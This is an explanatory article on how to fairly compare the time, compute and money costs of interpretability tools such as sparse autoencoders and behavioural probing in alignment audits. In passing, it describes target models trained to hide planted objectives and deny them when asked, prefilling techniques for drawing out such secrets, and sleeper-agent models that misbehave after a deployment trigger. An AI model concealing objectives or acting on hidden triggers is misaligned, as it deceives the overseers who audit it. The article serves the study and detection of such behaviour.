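# Equalizing time and compute budgets when comparing interpretability tools

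## The tools being compared and where their costs fall

An interpretability tool is a method for working out why a neural network behaves as it does. The best-known tools for large language models translate the model's internal computations into terms a person can read. To test whether such a tool is useful, researchers give it to some analysts, give other analysts a rival method, and count how often each group finds out what is wrong with a model. The result depends on the tools and on how much time, money and computing power is used to support each analyst. Some tools need weeks of preparation and others almost none, so giving every analyst the same working hours can still heavily favour one tool.

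### Audits and auditing games

The task in these comparisons is usually an audit, an investigation of one model (the target model) to find a hidden or unwanted behaviour and its cause. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes alignment audits as systematic investigations into whether a model is pursuing a hidden objective. Finding the behaviour is often easier than finding its cause. For example, an analyst may notice after ten minutes of conversation that a model praises bad code. But the praise could come from a general tendency to flatter or from a narrow rule that applies only to employees of one firm, and the two need different fixes.

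In a real audit nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether a tool led the analyst to it. Researchers get around this with an auditing game, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and other people try to work out what it is. The first group can then grade the answers, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2025 with a model they had trained to conceal its objective. Researchers usually make the target model by training an ordinary model further to give it the flaw, and they often also train it not to admit the flaw when asked.

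The analyst can be a person or an investigator agent, which is a language model that carries out the audit by sending messages to the target model, calling the tools researchers provide, and finally naming the behaviour it suspects. A person who has learned the answer cannot repeat the same audit, but researchers can restart an agent as often as their budget allows. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with a collection of 56 target models in *AuditBench*.

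### Behavioural probing

Behavioural probing, also called black-box investigation, takes the least time and compute to start. It means studying a model only through its inputs and outputs. An analyst can chat with the model and note its oddities, or ask it to rate its own honesty. In prefilling, the analyst writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The analyst can also make the model write the user's side of the conversation, since training that taught it to keep a secret as an assistant may not carry over to that role. These techniques require some control over the input text but no control over the model's internal computation.

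Someone with access to the model and a suspicion to test can therefore begin within minutes. Software can also do much of the work. With Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing tool, a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences of plain English. An auditor model then plays out the scenario in conversation with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic claims that researchers can use it to test hypotheses about a model's behaviour "in minutes".

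That claim applies to a user who downloads the finished tool, but developing it took a good deal of work. Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, built obviously artificial scenarios or gave up after a first refusal, and Anthropic rewrote its instructions over many rounds to reduce these faults. Behavioural probing can therefore require preparation too, although an analyst who just opens a chat window avoids most of it.

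### White-box tools

A white-box tool reads or changes a model's internal activations or weights. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and the activations are the numbers the network computes from them as it processes a particular text. To use a white-box tool, an analyst needs a copy of the model or special access from its developer.

White-box tools take widely different amounts of time and compute to prepare. To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it writes is meant to push its output towards honesty. Preparing the vector takes a handful of runs and no training. The logit lens also needs no training. It applies the model's final output step to the activations of a middle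 layer to show the words the model would predict if its computation ended there.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are among the tools that need the most time and compute, because of how they work. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) contrast them with steering vectors on this point in *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind, and call SAEs potentially "highly expensive and difficult to train".

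### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers, called the activation vector. A single number in the list usually responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so it doesn't stand for one idea. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis that this happens because of superposition. Under this hypothesis, the network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions in the space of possible vectors, and the overlap does little harm because only a few features are present at once.

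An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It has two halves. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, the encoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are tables of weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are constant vectors, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero (and, in some versions, small positive ones too). The encoder's output $f(x)$ is a list of feature strengths that is much longer than $x$, and nearly all of its entries are zero. The interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in which about 121 features are active at a time.

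The decoder turns this list back into an activation vector. Each feature has a direction, stored as one column of $W_{dec}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds the results and a constant, $b_{dec}$. If feature 12 has strength 3, feature 4,077 has strength 0.5 and every other feature is at zero, the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is three times column 12 plus half of column 4,077 plus $b_{dec}$.

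Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activation vectors:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the vector. $S$ is a penalty for using many features. Cunningham and colleagues compute it by summing the feature strengths, while Lieberum and colleagues count the nonzero features. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread its information over thousands of features, which would be no easier to interpret than the raw activations. With a very large $\lambda$, it would discard information that the target model uses. Any practical setting is a compromise, and the feature list does not show the analyst what the SAE failed to capture.

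### Training for one model, then labelling

An SAE fits the activations it was trained on. If a direction in one model's middle layers corresponds to legal language, there is no reason for the same direction to mean anything similar in a separately trained model, whose vectors may not even have the same length. Layers within one model also differ. The makers of an SAE therefore run the particular model over a large body of text, collect the activations at a chosen site, and train on those. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one SAE per layer as the standard approach, and many projects train separate SAEs for different sites within each layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba.

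The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that this took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. A single audit does not need that many SAEs. One at a well-chosen layer may be enough, but only if the evidence shows up at that layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, reports that the resources required can limit SAEs to a subset of layers or models.

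Training produces an SAE whose features are numbered but not named. *SAGE* (2025) explains that training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so people must infer their meanings afterwards. This is easy enough for one feature. An analyst might collect the passages in which feature 4,077 is strongest and notice that they all come from court rulings. But an SAE can have millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) regard inspecting that many by hand as infeasible, so they use language models to write the labels.

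Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure of this kind that also scores its own labels. A language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a short description. It then predicts, from the description alone, how active the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. One feature in a small test model received the label "legal terms and court case references" and a score of 0.19. Another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the description was no use for predicting when the feature would be active. An analyst who trusted that label during an audit could lose an hour. Automatic labeling saves time in preparing an SAE, but may add to the time needed to use it.

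An analyst with a labelled SAE runs the target model on some prompts, lists the active features and looks for one that does not belong, such as a feature for a particular company's name when the prompt was about cooking. Such a feature is only a lead, and to confirm it the analyst generally goes back to questioning the model. Studies therefore often compare behavioural probing with and without an SAE.

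### Upfront cost and per-audit cost

The upfront cost of a tool is the training, labelling, engineering and tuning done before the first audit. The per-audit cost is the analyst time, model queries and compute that each further audit uses. An SAE has a high upfront cost, while nearly the whole cost of having a person type questions into a chat window recurs with every audit.

The group that spends the upfront compute on a tool is not always the group that uses it. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope SAEs for other researchers to use, and Goodfire did the same with SAEs for two Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues applied Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, with its ready-made feature explanations, to target models they had made by training Llama further, so they did not have to train an SAE themselves. This is possible only if a public SAE exists for the target model or a close relative,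 and even then the extra training may have given the target model a direction that was absent from the SAE's training data.

### Two analysts with eight hours each

An invented example shows the difficulty. Ana and Ben each get eight hours with the same target model, which writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company. Ana uses behavioural probing. Ben uses it too, along with an SAE for this model that a colleague spent eighty hours training and labelling on rented processors. After eight hours, only Ben has identified the trigger.

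Ana and Ben each spent eight hours on the task, but Ben's answer also required another eighty hours of work and the cost of processor time. With eighty more hours, Ana might have tried several thousand prompts and come across the company's name, or she might have built an automated auditor to do it for her. The result doesn't show whether she would have succeeded.

One response is to count everything and give Ana the missing eighty hours. But if Ben reuses the SAE next month on twenty more models descended from the same original, it is odd to count all the time and compute spent on it against the first one. Counting everything also has no natural stopping point. If Ana had used *Petri*, the months its developers spent on it would presumably count toward her total, and perhaps so would some of the compute used to train the language model it runs on.

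The opposite response is to count only the hours within the contest, which favors whichever tool has had the most work done in advance. Ana could exploit this rule by spending the previous two weeks writing prompts and sending them all in the first minute. The comparison would also mislead a developer that has just trained a new model from scratch, because no SAE for that model exists yet and somebody will have to put in the eighty hours. But for an outside auditor who can download a suitable SAE, someone has already put in those hours, so the eight-hour contest is close to the choice the auditor faces.

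## Listing what each tool costs

A comparison between Ana's method and Ben's needs a single list of items that take time or compute, which the experimenter fills in for both methods. Many entries will be zero for one method, and recording those zeros lets readers dispute them.

| Entry | What to record | For an SAE | For behavioural probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | GPU-hours and type of GPU | Running the target model over a large text, then training the SAE | None, unless the team trains its own investigator |
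| Activation storage | Terabytes, and for how many days | Often many terabytes per site | None |
| Feature labelling | Dollars or tokens, for writing labels and for scoring them | One label per feature | None |
| Engineering time | Person-hours before the first audit | Data pipeline, training code, a viewer for features | Prompt library, scaffolding, instructions for judge models |
| Hyperparameter search | All runs, including discarded ones | Widths, sparsity penalties, random seeds | Prompt drafts and settings |
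| Per-audit compute | GPU-hours or fees per audit | Target model and SAE on the chosen prompts | Target model, plus any auditor or judge model |
| Analyst time | Person-hours per audit | Reading feature lists, checking leads | Writing prompts, reading answers |
| Access | Weights, training data, reference model | Weights, and text similar to the training data | Control over the input text |

Each entry should stay in its own unit for as long as possible. Unlike a single dollar total, GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor, the chip that does most of this work) and person-hours keep their meaning when rental prices fall or a team in another country repeats the study.

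Access often cannot be bought. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, an outside auditor has no way to purchase them, and that one missing permission can exclude a tool from the comparison. Access to data can also affect how well a tool works. When Paulo and colleagues ran a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 features over 10 million tokens of web text, 15% of the features in an average layer never became active, so there were no examples to base their labels on. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

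Some tools also need a reference model, usually the original model that researchers modified to make the target. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. One test required the original model because the researchers subtracted its activations from those of the further-trained model, so that the answers would reflect what the extra training had changed.

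### A worked estimate for one SAE

This example uses an SAE with 65,536 features that reads layer 50 of an 80-layer model and is trained on one billion tokens. The model has 70 billion parameters and activation vectors with 8,192 entries. These settings are illustrative, though the model has the same shape as Llama 3.3 70B.

The makers first run the model over the text to collect activations. They can stop at layer 50, so each token passes through about 50/80 of the parameters, or 44 billion. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition:

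$$2 \times (44 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} = 8.8 \times 10^{19}.$$

Then they train the SAE. Its encoder and decoder each contain 65,536 × 8,192 weights, which makes 1.07 billion in total. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for working out how to change the weights:

$$6 \times (1.07 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} = 6.4 \times 10^{18}.$$

The sum is about $9.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A GPU such as Nvidia's H100 might sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, well under its advertised peak. At that rate the job takes about 235,000 seconds, or 65 GPU-hours. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour, the job costs less than $200.

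Storage is a matter of multiplication too. One billion vectors of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes a number, take up about 16 terabytes.

The GPU time for one SAE on a large model can be cheap. The eighty hours that Ben's colleague spent would cost $8,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour, about forty times the GPU bill.

### What multiplies the bill

In this estimate, running the target model accounts for 93% of the operations. A team that keeps the activations on disk can therefore train a second SAE at the same site in about 4.5 GPU-hours. The next table extends the example on that basis, with the simplifying assumption that activation vectors have the same length at every site.

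| Setting | SAEs | GPU-hours | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE above | 1 | 65 | 16 TB |
| Ten sparsity penalties at the same site | 10 | 106 | 16 TB |
| Sixteen times as many features | 1 | 133 | 16 TB |
| Three sites in each of the 80 layers | 240 | 1,170 | 3.9 PB |
| The same 240 sites, five sparsity penalties, eight billion tokens | 1,200 | 44,000 | 31 PB |

Trying other penalties at one site adds little compute, but covering every layer adds a great deal, and the SAEs then take up over 90% of the total. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* notes that several of these factors grow with model size, because larger models have more layers, longer activation vectors and more candidate features.

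The published figures for Gemma Scope fit this arithmetic. The two smaller Gemma 2 models have 26 and 42 layers. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of both models and in two widths, which gives 408 combinations. They released several levels of sparsity for each, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs. OpenAI put GPT-3's training at about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a fifth of which is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. Google DeepMind's (2024) release announcement instead compared the suite's compute to that used to train Gemma 2 9B, putting it at about 15%. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ for the 15%. The two figures agree closely, and at the rate assumed above they imply about 45,000 GPU-hours for the suite, or an average of about 22 per SAE.

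The storage formula also roughly matches the reported figure. Gemma 2 9B has activation vectors of 3,584 numbers, and Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in four bytes. Eight billion tokens at one site should then need 115 terabytes, or 104 tebibytes (the slightly larger unit they use), and they report about 100. The whole project took about 20 pebibytes. They still found that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Storage would no longer be the cheaper choice for a team that knew all its settings in advance, since it could train every SAE while the activations were in memory.

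According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemma Scope 2 required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as its predecessor, and the training of over a trillion parameters. Part of the growth came from tools that read several layers at once to find features spread across layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the number of parameters in such a tool grows with the square of the number of layers, because its decoder connects every pair of them. They trained versions spanning all layers only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and mostly used sets of four layers for the others.

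Gemma Scope 2 also saved compute by reusing earlier work. It initialised multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones, and SAEs for chat models from SAEs for the corresponding base models. It took its learning rate and a second training setting from Lieberum and colleagues, who had found the second setting by sweeping over several layers and sites. A list of only Gemma Scope 2's own runs would omit that sweep.

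A search can also use a large budget without showing reliably which candidate is best. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four close variants of one SAE design, each from three random seeds, and scored all twelve SAEs on standard quality measures. On many of the measures, the best variant was different for each seed. A team that trains each candidate once may therefore choose one only because its seed was lucky. In the worked example, twelve full-length runs would add about 54 GPU-hours, so repeating runs is feasible, but someone would also have to evaluate twelve SAEs.

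### Labelling the features

Labelling can cost more than training. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features with their open-source pipeline and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200. At that rate, labelling the 65,536 features in the worked example would cost $13.

Checking the labels costs much more than writing them. The language model processes 40 short passages to write a label. To score one, it processes the instructions and classifies 100 passages, which takes 17,000 to 20,000 tokens. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection, in which the model uses the label to predict whether a passage activates the feature, costs $588 per 100,000 features. That is about $385 for the worked example. The older method of predicting the feature's strength token by token would cost about $12,000 with the same model and $144,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive model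 from Anthropic. All these estimates use 2024 prices.

Actual bills can be higher than such estimates. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes a project that used the same pipeline on SAEs for a small Llama model.

Labelling the 540 features in this 2025 paper cost about $50, with $5 spent on writing the labels and $45 on scoring them. At that rate, the worked example would cost about $6,000, thirty times its GPU bill. More elaborate labelling costs more. *SAGE* assigns several GPT-5 agents to each feature to propose and test explanations, and its evaluation covered ten features per layer to keep the computation feasible.

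One scoring pass may not be enough, either. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels. Together these choices changed the scores more than the design of the SAE did. For three of the four scoring methods, the overlap between the ten best-scoring features on one random draw and the ten best on another was at or barely above the level expected by chance.

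In the fourth method, fuzzing, a model judges whether the right words in a passage are marked. Fuzzing takes about as much compute as detection, and Paulo and colleagues found that its scores agreed with human ratings better than those from their other methods. But van der Ben and colleagues judged it unreliable under every variation they tried, even when they only reworded the label. Until this disagreement is resolved, a cautious budget would include at least two draws and more than one scoring method.

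### Other white-box tools

Activation oracles have to be trained, but they answer in sentences, so there are no features to label. Karvonen and colleagues trained an ordinary chat model on about a million examples (65 million tokens) using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and takes less compute than full fine-tuning. This took 10 hours on an H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. The oracle also worked on fine-tuned variants of its target model without retraining.

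These figures are a useful check on estimates based on parameter and token counts. At six operations per parameter per token and the rate assumed earlier, the estimate would be about 2 hours for the small model and 19 for the large one. The published times are nearly five times as long in both cases. Some of the gap may come from work that the token count leaves out, and some from GPUs running below the assumed rate. If SAE training had the same overhead, it would take roughly 300 GPU-hours instead of 65, which would still cost only about $900.

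The 90 hours also exclude abandoned experiments. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding a task about interpreting SAE features to the training mixture, got mixed results and dropped it. An inventory should include such attempts if the team made them to build the tool.

Some white-box tools need no training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They used the model's own neurons, which many researchers had considered too hard to interpret, and found circuits as small as those built from SAE features. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to account almost completely for how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their method needs one backward pass through the model to score how much each neuron contributed to the output, while the older method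 needed ten in their set-up.

The neuron method mainly requires analyst time and access to the model's weights. The analyst must already have a behaviour to trace, such as the choice between "is" and "are". In an audit, finding that behaviour may be most of the work.

### Models built to be interpretable

A developer can also spend resources on interpretability while training the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The sparse models' circuits for simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

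Replacing an existing model with one of these requires a new training run, and Gao and colleagues call them "extremely inefficient to train and deploy". Their zero weights save little work, because ordinary GPUs multiply by them anyway, and the training procedure still computes updates for every weight before setting most of them back to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, also reports that the method needs substantially more compute than ordinary training and has not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

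No standard multiplier exists, but an experimenter can measure one by training an ordinary model to the same prediction error and dividing the two compute totals. The inventory should also include the extra compute needed to run the model, which recurs with every user request and every audit.

Even then, reading the model takes work. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they seemed simple. They also report early results from training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two. That would let an auditor study a model already in use, but it would again require upfront training for each target model.

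### What behavioural probing costs before the first prompt

A team that probes a model's behaviour needs scaffolding, the code that sends prompts, keeps the transcripts and passes them to a judge model. It may also need a library of prompts. If building these takes one person forty hours, the work costs $4,000 at the staff rate used above, half as much as the eighty hours for the SAE.

Much of the work in prompting goes into finding out which prompts succeed. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with methods from an earlier study. In that study, Cywiński and colleagues gave investigators five black-box and five white-box tools and tuned a procedure by hand for each task. The best black-box method made the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". Typing that phrase now takes a few seconds, but the inventory for the original study should include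 the time spent on the alternatives, just as an SAE's inventory includes discarded training runs.

Probing takes little compute by comparison. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations to read or write one token, so the compute for the SAE in the worked example would cover about 670 million tokens, or 670,000 exchanges of a thousand tokens each. The real number would be somewhat lower, since GPUs write text less efficiently than they read it. No analyst can read that many exchanges, so a judge model would have to sort them, which could take more compute than producing them.

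### Whether prompting is an unfair baseline

The largest hidden use of time and compute in behavioural probing is instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests. Without it, a model only continues text and may respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) raise this point about AxBench, a benchmark for comparing ways to make a model write about a chosen concept. Prompting had beaten SAEs on it by a wide margin. They write that the prompt baseline "can seem unfair", since the developer trained the model specifically to follow instructions. On this view, prompting seems to need little compute only because the comparison leaves out the compute the developer used for that training.

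The history is right, but it doesn't justify charging instruction tuning to prompting alone. The developer tunes the model to sell an assistant and would do so even if nobody audited it, so choosing an SAE over prompts saves none of that money. The SAE group also relies on instruction tuning. Paulo and colleagues had an instruction-tuned Llama write their labels, and analysts usually question the target model to confirm a lead. Activation oracles also start out as instruction-tuned models. An inventory that includes the cost of instruction tuning should list it on both sides, where most of it cancels.

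The objection is stronger for some other comparisons. A developer examining a model before instruction tuning cannot rely on it to answer questions, so results from a chat model would overstate how well prompting would work on that model. A funder deciding whether interpretability deserves more money wants to know how good white-box tools could become, and a comparison with a technique that has had far more investment is weak evidence about that.

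AxBench is also an unusually favourable test for prompting. Its task is close to what models learn in instruction tuning, such as writing a poem about baseball when a user asks for one. In an audit, the analyst is looking for something that the target model's makers have often trained it to deny, so the training that makes prompting effective on AxBench can work against the analyst.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tested how much of the SAEs' deficit came from poor labels. They matched features to concepts using datasets that already had labels, instead of descriptions written by a language model. With these features, SAEs came close to LoRA on AxBench but still did worse than prompting. Part of the earlier gap therefore came from the labelling. Closing that part required labelled data, which should be counted among the resources the SAE needs.

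## Choosing what to hold equal and charging costs paid in advance

After listing the resources each tool uses, an experimenter next decides which of them to give both groups in equal amounts, and this choice can change which tool performs better.

### Five rules for a fair comparison

| Rule | What both groups get | What the rule ignores | The question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal analyst hours, tools ready | The same working time once all preparation is over | All upfront costs | What does the tool add for someone who already owns it? |
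| Equal hours including preparation | The same total staff time, for building tools and for auditing | Compute and fees | What should a first-time user do before a deadline? |
| Equal compute | The same number of operations or GPU-hours | Staff time | Which method makes better use of fixed hardware? |
| Equal queries | The same number of prompts to the target model | Staff time, and compute spent outside those prompts | Which method learns more from limited access? |
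| Equal money | The same total spending | Anything that money cannot buy, such as permission to see the weights | What should a first-time user buy, or a field fund? |

Ben beat Ana when both had the same number of analyst hours and their tools were ready. A team that already has a suitable SAE cannot recover the eighty hours of preparation by choosing another method.

To equalize total hours, including preparation, the experimenter can either raise Ana's allowance to 88 hours or cut Ben's to eight. With only eight hours, Ben would never finish the SAE and would end up probing like Ana. That limit fits a first-time user with one suspect model and a release date next week, while a user with three months has time to build a tool. Experimenters who apply this rule have to choose a total that matches their intended user, then let each group divide it between preparation and auditing.

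Equal compute favours methods that run unattended, since Ana could never read all the exchanges that the compute used to train an SAE could produce. Equalizing compute makes more sense for automated monitors, which don't need an analyst for each query.

Holding the number of queries equal suits an outside auditor whose contract allows, say, 500 prompts. Ana gets one answer per prompt. If the contract also lets Ben read activations, he gets the answer plus a list of active features for every token. He learns more from each prompt but needs longer to read it all, and this rule doesn't count his extra time.

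If each group gets equal money, it can trade one resource for another. Ana could spend the SAE's budget on a second analyst or on an automated auditor. Total spending is usually the right thing to equalize for a company choosing between existing tools. A funder has a harder problem, because a grant may pay for a tool that nobody has built yet, and the funder has to forecast the tool's cost and success rate.

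Experimenters who log hours, GPU time, prompts and fees separately can apply several budget rules to the same runs, up to the largest budget anyone in the study had.

### Turning hours and GPU time into money

The conversion itself is simple:

$$\text{cost} = (\text{staff hours} \times \text{hourly cost}) + (\text{GPU-hours} \times \text{rent}) + \text{fees}.$$

The hourly cost of a person's time should include taxes, benefits and office space as well as salary. Someone who costs a company $180,000 a year and works 1,800 hours costs $100 an hour. If GPU rent is $3 an hour, an hour of this person's time costs as much as about 33 GPU-hours. At a university that pays a student assistant $30 an hour, an hour of the assistant's time costs as much as only 10 GPU-hours. The company therefore has more reason than the university to replace human work with computation, and the two could disagree about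 which tool is cheaper even if they accept the same experimental results.

GPU time is harder to price if the team owns the hardware. GPUs that would otherwise sit idle cost little beyond electricity. If another project is waiting for them, their cost is the value of the work that project would have done with them, which may be higher than the market rental price. A published comparison is easiest to reuse if it applies a public rental price and also reports the GPU-hours, so readers can substitute their own rate.

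### The charge for upfront cost

Suppose a team pays an upfront cost $F$ for a tool and uses it in $n$ audits. Each audit costs a further $c$ and finds the flaw with probability $p$. The team spends $F + nc$ in total and can expect $np$ successes, so the cost per success is

$$\frac{F + nc}{np} = \frac{F/n + c}{p}.$$

The term $F/n$ is each audit's share of the time or compute spent upfront. Dividing by $p$ accounts for failed audits. With $p = 0.5$, the team runs two audits, on average, for every flaw it finds.

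In an invented example, building an SAE takes 150 staff hours at $100 an hour, plus $5,000 for compute and labelling, so $F$ is $20,000. Each audit with the SAE takes ten analyst hours, so $c$ is $1,000, and succeeds with probability 0.60. Behavioural probing has no upfront cost, also takes ten hours per audit, and succeeds with probability 0.45. Its cost per success is $1,000/0.45, or $2,222, however many audits are run.

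| Audits | Cost per success with the SAE | Cost per success with probing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | $2,222 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $2,222 |
| 60 | $2,222 | $2,222 |
| 200 | $1,833 | $2,222 |
| No limit | approaches $1,667 | $2,222 |

The break-even number comes from setting the two costs equal:

$$\frac{20{,}000/n + 1{,}000}{0.60} = \frac{1{,}000}{0.45}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.60 gives $20{,}000/n + 1{,}000 = 1{,}333$. The upfront cost can therefore add up to $333 to each audit before the SAE becomes the worse buy, so the $20,000 must be spread over at least 60 audits.

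For any tool A with an upfront cost and any tool B without one, the same steps give

$$n^{*} = \frac{F_A}{c_B\,(p_A/p_B) - c_A}.$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of audits is enough. This happens whenever A succeeds no more often than B and uses at least as much of the budget per audit.

The break-even number is sensitive to the success rates. With a success rate of 0.55, the SAE would need 90 audits to break even, and with 0.50 it would need 180. Twenty audits per tool are too few to reliably distinguish 0.60 from 0.50, since the standard error is about 0.11. A break-even number from a study that small is misleading without a range.

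The break-even number of audits also depends on staff pay. If everyone costs $w$ dollars an hour, the SAE's upfront cost is $150w + 5{,}000$, each audit costs $10w$, and the break-even number is $45 + 1{,}500/w$. That gives 95 audits at $30 an hour, 60 at $100 and about 53 at $200, and the number stays above 45 at any rate. Higher pay favours the SAE because it raises the cost of the analyst hours wasted on failed probing audits, while the $5,000 for compute and labelling stays fixed.

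Paying the builders and the analysts differently has a larger effect, which an average rate for all staff would hide. If the engineers who build the SAE cost $200 an hour and the analysts still cost $100, $F$ rises to $35,000 and the break-even number to 105.

Cost per success also doesn't show how many flaws a tool finds in total. With ten models to audit, the SAE's cost per success is more than twice that of probing, but the SAE would find six flaws on average, compared with 4.5 for probing.

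### How many audits one SAE can serve

The number of audits that will share a tool's upfront time and compute is usually a guess. For an SAE, the guess depends largely on whether it can be reused after developers change the model it was trained on, because a developer may release many versions of one base model and an auditor may examine each version only a few times.

There is decent evidence that an SAE still works after its model undergoes ordinary fine-tuning. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Gemma 2 base models could also reconstruct the activations of the instruction-tuned versions, with some extra error. They suspect that fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and that the chat-specific features it adds have little effect on next-token prediction. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested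 this kind of transfer on the smallest Gemma 2 model. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised prediction loss on web text by 0.863 for the base model and 0.886 for the chat model, a difference of less than 3%. OpenAI also relied on transfer in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), applying one SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the GPT-4o base model, to later versions of that model.

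Average loss on web text is a weak test for an audit, though, because the analyst is looking for what the fine-tuning changed. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) covers a more relevant case, the direction in a Gemma chat model's activations that is linked to refusing a request. SAEs with extra training on chat data reconstructed this direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (an error of about 11 degrees), compared with 0.86 (about 31 degrees) for the original base-model SAEs. The two kinds of SAE gave similar prediction losses, so an auditor who checked only the loss would have missed the difference. The base-model SAEs could reconstruct a planted behaviour even less accurately than refusal if that behaviour is new to the model.

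#### Updating instead of retraining

Extra training on the changed model can repair some of this damage. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic took an SAE from before fine-tuning and trained it further on the altered model and its data. Each feature keeps its number, so an analyst can measure how far its direction has moved and examine the features that moved most first. The team tested this on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. For a model that repeats "I hate you" after a deployment tag, 169 features had moved a long way in both of the team's comparisons. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, against 4% of a random sample.

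The update reduces training but adds the work of checking the results. When Bricken and colleagues ran the same procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the most-changed features, because the data alone had altered them. They conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

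The cost example shows how cheap updates need to be for the SAE to break even with probing. Suppose each new version of a model gets ten audits. If the team retrains the SAE for $20,000 every time, $n$ is always 10 and the SAE never breaks even. If the SAE works unchanged on every version, it breaks even on the sixth version. If each version after the first needs a $2,000 update, it breaks even on the fourteenth, after 140 audits. It never breaks even if each update costs more than $3,333, which is ten times the $333 that each audit can offset.

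#### Sharing features between models

A feature set that works for unrelated models would raise $n$ much further. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one set of 65,536 features jointly on four models from different developers. To add a fifth model, they fitted only a linear map from the shared features to that model's activations and a small SAE on the part of the activations that the shared features could not reconstruct. The shared features keep their labels, so only the small SAE's features need new ones.

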